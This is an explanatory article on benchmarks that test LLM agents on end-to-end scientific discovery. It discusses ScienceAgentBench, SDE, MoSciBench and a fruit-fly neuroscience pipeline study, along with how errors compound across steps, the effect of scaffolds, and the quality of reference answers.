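# Benchmarks for LLM agents on end-to-end scientific discovery

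## What end-to-end scientific benchmarks test

A benchmark for end-to-end scientific discovery is a fixed set of research problems, with scoring rules, that tests whether an AI system can carry an investigation from a question and raw data to a correct conclusion. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now load data, write and run analysis code, test hypotheses and draft papers. Most older scientific benchmarks test a single step, such as answering a factual question or predicting a value from an already cleaned table. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether the model could have produced the table or known that the prediction was the right thing to compute.

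*From Automation to Autonomy* (Zheng, Deng et al., 2025), a survey of LLMs in science, distinguishes three levels of independence. A "tool" performs a defined task within one stage of research, under supervision. An "analyst" handles a sequence of tasks within limits a researcher sets, and a "scientist" moves through several stages, from hypothesis to conclusion, with little human intervention. Tests of single steps are enough to evaluate a tool, but claims about analysts and scientists need evidence from tests that span several steps.

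### Agents, scaffolds and scores

An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a code interpreter, reads the result and chooses its next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that formats prompts, routes tool calls and controls the loop. Some papers call it a harness, but usage varies, and Hugging Face tries to clarify the terms in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

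An agent's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) ran the same models in different scaffolds on 104 data-analysis problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 8 points out of 100 in a simple scaffold, which showed it samples from the files once and then let it revise its code after error messages. It averaged 56 in a scaffold that let it open, filter and reread files as it went. OpenAI's o3 gained only 3 points from the same change, from 25 to 28. These models are old, but a benchmark score still measures a particular model and scaffold together.

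A benchmark consists of tasks, each with inputs and criteria for success, plus graders that score the attempts. A grader can be a program, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output). Some graders check only the final answer, while others also check the trace, the record of the agent's tool calls, results and written reasoning. Because agents behave differently from run to run, evaluators usually repeat each task and report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The score also depends on how they combine the attempts. If an agent succeeds on 75% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and in all three about 42% of the time.

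### One question, two tasks

An isolated task tests one step with everything else fixed in advance. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes one based on the question of whether a drug's chemical structure predicts its toxicity. The agent must train a model on ClinTox, a ready-made dataset of drugs, to predict toxicity and regulatory approval, and save the predictions for a test set. It passes if the predictions score at least 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

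An end-to-end version might give the agent only the question and a folder of trial records, structure files and approval lists. The agent would have to work out which files matter, notice that one lists drugs by trade name and another by chemical name, join the two, remove duplicates and decide what counts as toxic. It would then have to choose a model, check it on drugs left out of training, and say how far the result supports an answer. A faulty join early on could lead to a wrong conclusion even if the model trains without any error.

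The end-to-end version differs from the other in four ways: the data are unprepared, the agent makes the choices, later steps depend on earlier ones, and the conclusion must follow from the evidence.

Unprepared data are the most visible difference, though perhaps not the most important. KramaBench covers six fields with about 1,700 files, more than 1,500 of them in astronomy, and a system has to search a field's whole collection for the files it needs. When Lai and colleagues gave the systems only the relevant files, overall accuracy rose by at most 7 points, so most of the difficulty lay in the steps after the search.

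A benchmark that fixes a study's design in advance can't test how well agents make design choices. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) leaves those choices to the agents, which must rediscover published findings, most of them about the behaviour of language models, by running their own experiments. Their failures came mainly from planning the research and drawing conclusions from evidence, and much less from low-level coding. Agents had particular trouble designing controls, the comparison conditions that rule out other explanations.

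Code can run and return the requested number without supporting the scientific conclusion drawn from it. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions about data by the kind of claim they required. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 95% of the open-ended questions that required describing the data, but 53% of those that required estimating an intervention's effect. Stronger models picked the right variables more often, but still chose unsuitable analyses or drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. These were separate questions on structured datasets, so models show this weakness even when the work is neither long nor messy.

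### How errors multiply across steps

Dependence between steps has a simple arithmetic. Suppose an investigation has ten steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 0.9, every step must be right, and success at one step has no effect on the chance of success at another. The chance that the whole investigation succeeds is then

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

An agent that looks reliable at each step would fail almost two investigations in three. In general, n independent steps with success probability p succeed together with probability pⁿ:

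| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), a report on an agent's attempts at whole research projects, uses this reasoning to explain why moderate failure rates per step leave very few complete projects. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses a more encouraging consequence of the same formula. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. This is between six and seven steps at 90% reliability per step and about 69 at 99%, so small improvements in steps that already work well can make much longer investigations feasible.

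The formula does not closely predict how real agents perform. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on software workflows by having 19 models attempt subtasks both alone and in chains. For chains of 20 subtasks, the product of the separate pass rates predicted 41% success, but the models achieved 74%. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Their grader checks only the end of the chain and the earlier steps it depends on, so some mistakes in the middle do not affect the result. Success is also correlated within a run, since a model that does well early in a workflow tends to do well in the rest.

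It is unclear how far these encouraging results carry over to science. In APIFlow-Bench, every obstacle on the path comes with documentation or an accurate error message, whereas an unsuitable statistical test usually runs to the end and returns a plausible number. Agents can in principle catch such mistakes later, which would also raise the success rate above the simple product. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems on general rather than scientific tasks. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents recover.

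Dependence between steps can also hurt the agent if a longer job makes it worse at each step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. According to the survey, long runs are likely to end either well or in complete derailment, and there is no reliable way yet to predict which. The 35% figure is therefore a reason to measure whole investigations, but a poor substitute for measuring them.

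### The case for testing steps first

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) responded to the difficulty of whole investigations by proposing that researchers assess agents on the individual tasks of a scientific workflow before making bold claims about automating all of it. Automating data-driven research requires developing models, analysing data and drawing figures, so an agent that fails at any one of these cannot do it. They also doubted the end-to-end evaluations of the time, in which an LLM reviewer scored papers that another AI system had written. A program with a checkable output seemed to them a more reliable basis for evaluation.

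ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks drawn from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Nine specialists validated the tasks. Each task consists of an instruction, a dataset description, optional expert advice, and a reference program adapted from the paper's code. The agent sees everything except the reference program and must produce a single Python file. Evaluators run the file and apply a task-specific criterion, such as a minimum accuracy, a match with reference values, or an LLM judge's score for a figure. To block shortcuts, ScienceAgentBench removes a few data points from most test sets and, where a task involves training a model, replaces the test labels with dummy values.

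The published scores are now out of date. The best agent in the main 2024 comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold that let it run and correct its own code, solved 32.4% of the tasks without expert advice, counting the best of three attempts. Outside that comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview, which used more computation on reasoning, reached 42.2%. Short tasks also show where agents fail, which is of more lasting use than the scores and would not be clear from one wrong number at the end of a long investigation. When human raters scored the programs stage by stage, they found that failed programs had often already gone wrong when loading and processing the data.

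An agent that fails a necessary step cannot automate research, but passing a separate test of every step does not show that it can, because someone else has chosen the steps, put them in order and supplied correct inputs for each. *HeurekaBench* (2026) similarly objects that developers present their agents as partners in open-ended research, but evaluators test them on more straightforward questions.

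*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both the final step of an analysis and the whole analysis. The data come from experiments in which researchers use light to switch neurons in fruit flies on or off and film how the flies walk. The analysis compares ten genetic lines of flies with a control group to see whether the switching changes how long a leg stays on the ground in each step. Given prepared measurements, agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the final statistical comparison correctly in all three trials. When agents had to start from the raw data and complete the seven stages of work between video and answer, none passed in any of 12 trials, and they detected only 1 of 48 significant effects.

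These results partly support Chen and colleagues. Every agent failed at one of the seven stages, tracking the flies' bodies through the video, even as an isolated task, so a test of single steps would have predicted difficulty with the full task. But when Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' tracking with correct tracking, the final comparison still failed every time. When they supplied correct inputs from all the earlier stages, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent, here with Opus 4.6) passed two of three trials and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.4, passed one.

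The agents also did worse on some stages within the full project than when they were given those stages separately. One stage requires a model that locates 21 points on each fly's body. On a scale where 1.0 is a pass, Claude Code averaged 1.38 on this stage by itself and 0.70 within the full project, although the graders used the same kind of fresh test data and ignored any errors from earlier stages. In the full project, the agents trained their networks for fewer rounds, left out useful processing steps and submitted files in the wrong format. So one can't calculate the success rate for a full project by multiplying the success rates of stages tested separately.

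Half of the 12 trials gave the agent only the scientific goal, while the other half included full instructions for every stage. The instructions made no difference to the final pass rate. On this problem, the agent seemed to have less trouble knowing which steps to take than carrying them all out properly in one job. The study covers only one pipeline and two model families as of June 2026, and newer models may well get further.

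### Where the right answers come from

Both kinds of test depend on the quality of their reference answers, the answers, hypotheses or data files that a benchmark treats as correct. Horstmann and colleagues point to a cell-counting task in ScienceAgentBench that tolerates an average error of 30 cells, although some of the images contain as few as nine. Their own checks turned up bugs in scientists' reference code that had survived peer review. The problem is greater for end-to-end tasks, where several different analyses may be defensible and no column of held-out labels settles the matter. Builders of these benchmarks draw on six main sources:

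- Published studies: the builders take a finding, or the files behind it, from research that scientists have already done.
- Simulated data: the builders write the process that generates the data, and so know the answer exactly.
- Experimentally established facts: the data are real, and an experiment has settled the answer independently of the analysis.
- Virtual laboratories: the agent runs experiments in a simulation whose rules the builders know.
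- Expert rubrics: specialists write a list of separate criteria, and people or LLM judges grade the output against it.
- Expert and laboratory checks: specialists examine a new result, or a laboratory tests it, after the agent has produced it.

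## SDE: the same research tested as separate questions and as whole projects

The fruit-fly study compared isolated and end-to-end tasks within a single analysis. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison across biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Its benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), has short questions drawn from scientists' own research. It also has projects in which a model proposes a hypothesis, a program tests it, and the model uses the result to propose a better one. Researchers can therefore check whether models that answer questions about a piece of research also do well when they have to carry it out.

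### From research projects to 1,125 questions

A project in SDE is a research aim, such as finding a way to make a particular molecule. A scenario is a self-contained piece of reasoning, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, that can serve several projects. Each question is one concrete problem within a scenario.

In each field, a panel of experts picked roughly ten scenarios from current or past research, 43 in all, with at least five questions per scenario. Contributors used templates to turn records from open datasets, such as chemical reactions from US patents, into questions where such datasets existed. They wrote other questions by hand, especially those about laboratory technique. A panel then reviewed every question and kept it only if the members agreed that it was valid and its answer correct. The final set has 486 questions in materials science, 276 in chemistry,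 200 in biology and 163 in physics.

A program scores each answer from 0 to 1. Most questions require an exact match, but a numerical answer may only need to fall within a set range, and a proposed molecule can earn partial credit for resembling the correct one. SDE averages the scores within each scenario, then averages the scenarios within each field. The five questions on identifying molecules from infrared spectra therefore count as much together towards the chemistry score as the 58 on estimating molecular properties.

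### One project, from question to full loop

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ones that a chemist can buy. SDE links its retrosynthesis project to three scenarios: retrosynthesis, reaction mechanisms and predicting reaction products. One sample question shows a molecule and four ways of breaking it apart, and the model must choose the poor strategy. The reference answers are based on known reaction patterns. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the retrosynthesis scenario.

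The project uses 100 difficult target molecules, and for each one the model must produce a complete route, which may take several reactions. The loop works as follows:

1. The scaffold retrieves three known routes to similar molecules and adds them to the prompt.
2. The model proposes a route.
3. Programs check that every molecule is chemically valid, that every reaction matches one in a database, and that the starting materials are on sale. If a reaction is missing from the database, the software tries to substitute a similar one.
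4. The scaffold keeps the ten best routes, judged by how hard it would be to make the molecules that are not on sale. It gives the model one of these routes, with a description of its problems, to revise.
5. The search stops when a route passes every check or the model has used 100 queries.

The metric here is the solve rate, the share of targets for which the model finds a valid route. "Valid" means only that the route passes these checks, since no chemist tries the routes in a laboratory.

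GPT-5 solved 53% of the targets, compared with 83% for the best conventional method, which combines a specialised reaction-prediction model with a search algorithm. Only 29% of the individual steps that GPT-5 proposed were valid. The most common problem was a reaction missing from the database, but the models also made bookkeeping errors. In 19% of its steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to update its list of molecules correctly after breaking one apart, a weakness that a multiple-choice question about a single reaction would not reveal.

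GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, solved 60% of the targets, seven points more than GPT-5. Song and colleagues emphasize this result, but they ran each model only once. With 100 targets, that difference is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4o is better. The gap between the language models and the best conventional method is much less likely to be due to chance.

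### The gap between science quizzes and SDE questions

The usual point of comparison is GPQA, which *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) describes as 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on its 198-question Diamond subset. On SDE it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology, and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly higher in biology, at 0.71, but no model beat GPT-5 in the other three fields. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between scenarios. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis but 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data.

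Song and colleagues conclude that a model can score well on general science questions and still lack the reasoning that research requires. The results support that but don't show that the research context causes the difference, because the two sets of questions are not matched for difficulty. The researchers say that some SDE scenarios, such as inferring a metal atom's charge and spin from a structure alone, are practically impossible for human experts without software. The question formats also differ. A guess is right half the time on SDE's true-or-false questions and almost never when the answer is a molecular structure. The contributors adapted some of the chemistry questions from GPQA. A cleaner test would present the same problem with and without its research context.

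Song and colleagues argue that the difference is one of kind because methods that raise scores in coding and mathematics help less on SDE. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high changed its scores in biology, materials science and physics by no more than 0.02, although its chemistry score rose from 0.53 to 0.60. They suggest that discovery depends more on other abilities, such as formulating problems and interpreting imperfect evidence. But scores would also level off if the remaining questions required facts the model did not know or calculations it could not do without tools, or if the reference answers contained errors. In one materials scenario, models from four companies made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions. Song and colleagues think similar training data is a plausible cause, but the answer key could also be wrong and should be rechecked for those questions.

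More computation does seem to help with some of the hardest questions. Song and colleagues collected the 86 questions, two from each scenario, on which the leading models made the most mistakes. The Decoder reported that the standard models all scored below 0.12 on this subset, while GPT-5-pro, which cost 12 times as much to run as GPT-5, reached 0.224. Choosing questions this way lowers the scores of the models whose mistakes were counted, and GPT-5-pro does not appear to have been one of them, so the selection may explain part of its lead.

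### Project results by model

Song and colleagues tested only four models on all eight projects because projects cost much more to run than questions. The table gives one main measure for each of seven projects and the average question scores from their *Supplementary Information*. GPT-5-chat is a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning.

| Task and measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-chat | Conventional method |
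|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: average score | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.600 | 0.491 | – |
| Synthesis routes: targets solved | 53% | 53% | 42% | 49% | 83% |
| Drug-like molecules: search score for one protein target | 0.695 | 0.865 | 0.749 | 0.717 | 0.794 |
| Metal complexes: runs that found the best one | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Crystals: share stable, unique and new | 55% | 39% | 48% | 44% | 3% |
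| Proteins: best score found | 0.856 | below 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.858 | 0.751 |
| Gene editing: genes with the desired effect | 83 | 83 | 74 | 50 | – |
| Equations: share accurate beyond the training range | 52% | 48% | 52% | 34% | 3% |

The crystal comparison probably favors the language models, because they started from known stable crystals and kept the most stable candidates after each round. The conventional method is a generative model that does not search this way.

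In the eighth project, models look for the lowest-energy arrangement of 12 interacting magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. There are only 4,096 possible arrangements, so a computer can check them all. DeepSeek-R1 found the lowest, with an energy of −19.98, while GPT-5 got no lower than −13.16. The main paper implies that R1 beat the conventional method, but the supplement shows that both reached the exact minimum.

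### Whether question scores predict project scores

The question scores give some indication of how models do on the projects. GPT-5 has the highest average question score and comes first or joint first in five of the seven projects in the table. GPT-5-chat has the lowest average of the four models and comes last in three projects. Song and colleagues also point to agreement within subjects, because models did poorly on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most did poorly on the spin problem.

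Retrosynthesis is SDE's main example of good scores on the questions but disappointing results on the project. The project on drug-like molecules may be another. The main paper lists it among the successes that match GPT-5's strong scores on molecular properties, but in the supplement GPT-5 does worse than a conventional program on two of the three objectives tested. The randomness setting might account for some of this, since GPT-5 accepted only one value, which was higher than the one used for the other models.

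In the metal-complex project, by contrast, three models succeeded at the first task although no model did well on the related questions, which concern properties such as charge, spin and the voltage at which a complex gains an electron. The task was to search 1.37 million candidates for the complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud. Each run began with 20 complexes and their calculated properties. The model proposed ten more per round for up to 20 rounds, and a simulation returned their properties. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 found the best complex from all five starting sets, within 100 proposals.

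Song and colleagues infer that a model may not need precise knowledge of how structure determines properties if it can tell which changes lead to improvement. They also credit "serendipity", or lucky finds during a guided search. The first explanation seems plausible for polarisability, which tends to increase with large, electron-rich components, so a model could make considerable progress by following that simple trend. However, the questions test different properties from the one the project optimises, and only ten cover metal-complex properties and eight cover voltages. The result may reflect how well the questions match the project more than whether knowledge matters.

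Some of the other links are even looser. SDE pairs the protein project with questions on where proteins sit in a cell, how to deliver gene-editing tools and which molecules have similar properties. None of these questions tests the project's task of choosing mutations that improve a protein. A weak relationship between question scores and project scores could simply mean that the questions cover the wrong skills, and better questions might predict project scores well.

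The sample is also very small. Song and colleagues compare question scores with project results case by case and do not report a correlation. A correlation of 0.5 across eight independent projects would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.9. Testing four models on each project doesn't solve this, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same scenarios. The counterexamples show that question scores can mislead about a particular project, but there are too few projects to estimate how often this happens.

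### Persistence, feedback and what the projects leave out

A model answers each question once, but in a project it makes many proposals and only the best one counts. If each proposal has an independent probability q of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model that succeeds with only 2% of its proposals would have about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real proposals are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model with weak knowledge can still score well on a project.

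Repeated attempts can't explain all the results. In the protein project, a simple evolutionary search with the same starting sequences and settings scored 0.751, well below R1's 0.871. On equations, a conventional program using a comparable amount of computation reached 3% accuracy, compared with 52% for GPT-5 and R1. The language models' proposals clearly helped there. Retrosynthesis also allows 100 queries, but a route fails if any part of it fails, so repeated attempts help less.

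Much of the persistence comes from the scaffold, which runs the simulations, ranks the results, keeps the best candidates and decides when to stop. The model does not choose the research question, find the data or design the test. SDE's projects are therefore end-to-end only in a limited sense, and are closer to guided optimisation than to a whole investigation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one evolutionary search strategy and one way of prompting, and call for tests with other algorithms and with agents.

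As in KramaBench, a different scaffold could change the results considerably. According to 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on research at Tsinghua University, one DeepSeek model recovered 21% of hidden formulas in Codex but 73% in a scaffold designed for the task, which brought it level with Codex running GPT-6 Astra.

A good project score may not show that a model revised its hypotheses in response to evidence. SDE's gene-editing project follows the protocol of *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024), an agent that designs genetic experiments. In each of five rounds, the model picks 128 genes to alter in human immune cells, and the scaffold looks up the outcomes in data from a past experiment. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran the same agent on the same dataset, but in some runs they shuffled the results before showing them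 to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 78.8 effective genes with true feedback and 79.4 with shuffled feedback. It seems to have relied on what it already knew about genes and learned nothing useful from the experiments. The best SDE score, 83, is too close to these figures to show by itself that newer models did anything different.

More recent evidence suggests that language models do use feedback. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 20 past gene screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. Removing the experimental results lowered every language model's score, although they note that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. Running each SDE project with shuffled feedback would be a simple way to separate prior knowledge from learning during the search.

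A search may also succeed without finding the explanation. SDE counts an equation as accurate if all its predictions fall within 10% of the true values, whether or not its terms correspond to the forces at work. MechBench, another benchmark from the Tsinghua team, scores the law and the mechanism behind it separately. 机器之心 reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the law in 35% of cases and the mechanism in 14%.

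There appear to be no published SDE scores for models released in 2026. The closest newer project-level test is *SciDesignBench* (2026), which has 520 tasks in 14 scientific domains. Models must propose designs that meet specified targets, such as molecules with particular properties. The seven models tested include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in SDE, no model family led throughout. Most failures were scientific errors, whereas many in SDE's retrosynthesis project were formatting errors. *SciDesignBench* doesn't pair its design tasks with questions from the same research, so it can't show whether question scores have become a better guide to project performance.

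## MoSciBench: hypotheses that need several kinds of data

SDE's projects give a model its starting data and a fixed program that tests each proposal. In many investigations, someone must first connect different kinds of data. For example, a climate researcher may need to connect satellite images with rainfall measurements. Researchers call each kind of data a modality. Cross-modal alignment means matching records from different modalities that describe the same subject, place or time.

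*Towards Multimodal Data-Driven Scientific Discovery Powered by LLM Agents* (Liu, Zeng and Liu, ICLR 2026) introduced MoSciBench, which tests whether agents can combine different kinds of data as part of a complete analysis. It has 88 tasks in six fields: climate science, earth science, biomedical engineering, health psychology, population genomics and cheminformatics (the computational study of chemical data). The tasks use seven kinds of data: readings from several sensors over time, tables, satellite images, mass spectra, molecular structures, matrices of genetic variants, and numerical arrays in HDF format. The best agent answered 48.94% of the tasks correctly, and Liu and colleagues attribute more than 60% of the failures to problems aligning the different kinds of data.

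The details of how the tasks were built, the scores of individual models and the breakdown of errors come from a machine-written summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes. Some of the summary's numbers contradict one another, so anyone who needs exact values should confirm them in the paper or its code repository.

### Why one dataset is not enough

A question needs several datasets when its answer depends on how their records pair up. Suppose the question is whether rainfall varies more where the land is rugged. Relief images show how rugged each place is, and a table shows how much its rainfall varies. Even a full list of both sets of values would not give the answer, because the correlation depends on which ruggedness value belongs with which rainfall value. Here are four invented map cells:

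| Map cell | Ruggedness (from images) | Rainfall variability (from a table) |
|---|---|---|
| 2° south | 1 | 10 |
| 9° south | 2 | 20 |
| 10° south | 3 | 30 |
| 31° south | 4 | 40 |

The two quantities have a correlation of exactly 1 when paired this way. Reversing one column would give −1, and other pairings of the same eight numbers would give values in between.

Each MoSciBench task consists of an instruction, multimodal data files and a rule for checking the answer. The instruction gives the scientific context, the hypothesis and the answer format, but the agent decides how to explore, prepare and model the data.

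A question that mentions two datasets might be answerable from one. For example, if the rugged cells in a region all lie at high latitudes, an agent could use the coordinates in the rainfall table instead of the relief images. Testing agents with each dataset removed in turn would show how many tasks need both.

### From a published paper to a task

The builders made the tasks in four stages:

1. **Extracting data.** They chose openly licensed papers that pose a clear question about data, collected the datasets, and recorded the variable names and the places and times covered.
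2. **Processing and aligning.** They screened the data for missing values and anomalies, combined sources, and standardised units, timestamps and spatial references. They then aligned the datasets through shared identifiers.
3. **Writing instructions.** They turned the paper's question into an instruction that keeps its scientific aim without prescribing the steps. They also set a reference answer and a format, such as a category, a true-or-false verdict or a blank to fill in.
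4. **Human verification.** Annotators wrote a complete script for each task, using only the released data, and checked that its results agreed with the reference answer within a tolerance. They discarded tasks whose results contradicted the published finding.

The second stage does much of the alignment. The agent receives files with consistent units and dates, and with identifiers that link them, such as a person's study number or a map cell. It still has to find the right identifier, join the records correctly, and turn an image or a signal into something it can compare with the other data. But it doesn't have to reconcile two map projections or correct a sensor clock that has drifted. MoSciBench therefore probably understates how hard it is to align unprepared data.

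The fourth stage is a strength because it shows that there is at least one way to get from the released files to the reference answer. A benchmark that copied findings from papers without checking them couldn't guarantee this. However, because the builders discarded published findings that the papers' own data didn't support, MoSciBench can't test whether an agent would notice one.

### A worked example: relief and rainfall

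One earth science task asks for the direction of the correlation between topographic complexity and the variability of precipitation. The agent receives a folder of relief images and a file of precipitation measurements over time. The name of each image contains its map cell, so "31S_53W" means 31 degrees south and 53 degrees west. A sound analysis goes as follows:

1. The agent reads the cell from each image's name and finds the precipitation series for the same cell.
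2. It computes a complexity score xᵢ for each image i, for instance from how much the height varies, and a variability score yᵢ for the matching series, such as its standard deviation.
3. It computes Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores, where x̄ and ȳ are their averages: r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].
4. It tests whether r differs from zero by more than chance would explain, and reports the direction in the required format.

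If the agent ignores the identifiers and pairs images with table rows by position, it can match the wrong cells, because software often sorts file names as text, which puts "10S" before "2S". With the four invented cells, the images would come in the order 10, 2, 31, 9, with ruggedness scores of 3, 1, 4 and 2. The table would stay in numerical order, with variability scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The correlation would drop from 1 to 0. The program would give no warning, because both lists have four entries and it would calculate the correlation correctly for the mismatched pairs.

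A partly wrong join also weakens the measured correlation. If a fraction f of the cells pair up correctly and the rest pair at random, the expected correlation is roughly f × r, where r is the true correlation. Take 100 cells with a true correlation of 0.6. If all of them pair correctly, the usual test statistic, t = r√[(n − 2)/(1 − r²)], is about 7.4, far above the value of about 2 needed for significance at the 5% level. If only a fifth pair correctly, the correlation falls to about 0.12 and t to about 1.2. The agent would then report that it found no relationship, even though it ran the test correctly. It could avoid this error by joining on the identifier, counting how many records match and checking a few cells by hand.

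### Scores, and what agents can do without the data

Liu and colleagues adapted existing scaffolds that were not designed for multimodal data. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and actions, such as running code. Reflexion also has the model criticise a failed attempt before trying again, and RAG-ReAct lets the model retrieve reference material. Agents had an hour for each task. The accuracy figures are averages over the six fields, so a field with 13 tasks counts as much as one with 17.

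| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | ReAct | 48.9% |
| o4-mini | Reflexion | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RAG-ReAct | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | ReAct | 36.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | ReAct | 17.4% |
| Any model | No data, question only | 0–10.5% |

All of these models date from 2025, and there appear to be no published MoSciBench scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. GPT-5-mini's result is puzzling because it scored about a third as high as o4-mini in the same scaffold, even though OpenAI released it later. A poor fit with the scaffold or trouble with the answer format seems at least as likely an explanation as weaker scientific ability.

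The no-data baseline matters because the tasks come from published papers, which a model may have seen in training. Scores of 10.5% or less suggest that models could rarely recall or guess the answers. If many tasks were true-or-false questions, guessing would have produced higher scores, unless the models often declined to answer. The baseline doesn't rule out that an agent given the data uses a half-remembered finding to choose between two analyses.

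Results varied widely by type of question. The best agent scored 81.8% on causal inference, 35.7% on discovering patterns and 33.3% on correlations. These percentages are rough, because the 88 tasks are split among five question types, an average of fewer than 18 each. The causal score is still surprising, given GPT-5.4's trouble with causal questions in Shi and colleagues' tests. The Paper Notes summary suggests that agents do well when the hypothesis has a clear direction, and badly when they must detect weak associations or hidden structure. The form of the answer may also contribute to the gap, since a direction is easier to match than a number or a list of places.

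Liu and colleagues conclude that multimodal discovery is substantially harder than work with one kind of data. This is plausible, but comparing benchmarks can't establish it, because the best system scored only 25% on *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a predecessor whose tasks each use one kind of data. A better test would give agents the same MoSciBench tasks with the files already joined, much as Horstmann and colleagues replaced the agents' fly tracking with correct tracking.

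### How much of the failure is alignment

For o4-mini in ReAct, the best agent, Liu and colleagues sorted each failure into one of three categories. Alignment errors are mismatches between modalities, whether in the agent's plan or in its code. Modelling errors concern how the agent represents the data, plans the analysis or calculates. Reasoning errors are faulty statistical or logical inferences. The reported shares are percentages of all tasks and correspond to whole numbers out of 88:

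| Type of error | Share of all tasks | Number of tasks | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 31.8% | 28 | 62% |
| Modelling | 13.6% | 12 | 27% |
| Reasoning | 5.7% | 5 | 11% |
| All failures | 51.1% | 45 | 100% |

Alignment errors accounted for 28 of the 45 failures, or 62%, which agrees with the abstract's "over 60%". They caused failure on just under a third of all the tasks.

These shares don't show how much perfect data alignment would raise the score, because an agent that joins its files wrongly might also have gone on to choose the wrong model. If each failure is counted under its earliest error, 60 tasks got past alignment, 12 of those (20%) failed at modelling, and 5 of the remaining 48 (10%) failed at reasoning. If the 28 tasks that failed at alignment had the same failure rates at the later stages, perfect alignment would raise accuracy to 0.80 × 0.90, or about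 72%. Adding the full 31.8% to the current score would give 81%. Alignment is the largest obstacle on either calculation, although the category is broad enough to include some poor planning as well as faulty joins.

### Domain knowledge and workflow steps

Liu and colleagues tried two ways of helping the best agent. One added knowledge about the task's scientific field to the prompt, and the other added a short human-written workflow that divided the task into explicit steps with checkpoints.

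The domain knowledge lowered average accuracy from 48.4% to 44.9%, while the workflow raised it to 54.1%. (The 48.4% figure differs from the 48.9% reported elsewhere in the summary.) The workflow helped most in climate science, where accuracy rose from 57.1% to 71.4%, and in earth science, where it rose from 35.7% to 50.0%. Alignment errors fell from 31.8% to 27.3% of tasks. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a clear procedure helps more than extra facts, which may add noise.

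These changes involve few tasks. Climate science and earth science have 14 tasks each, so each of those gains is two tasks. The summary gives the effect of domain knowledge for only two fields, climate science and cheminformatics, and accuracy fell by one task in each. Over the whole benchmark, the workflow improved the result by about five tasks and removed four alignment errors. Even if those five were the only tasks whose outcome changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16. A person also chose the workflow's steps, and choosing them is part of what an end-to-end benchmark should test.

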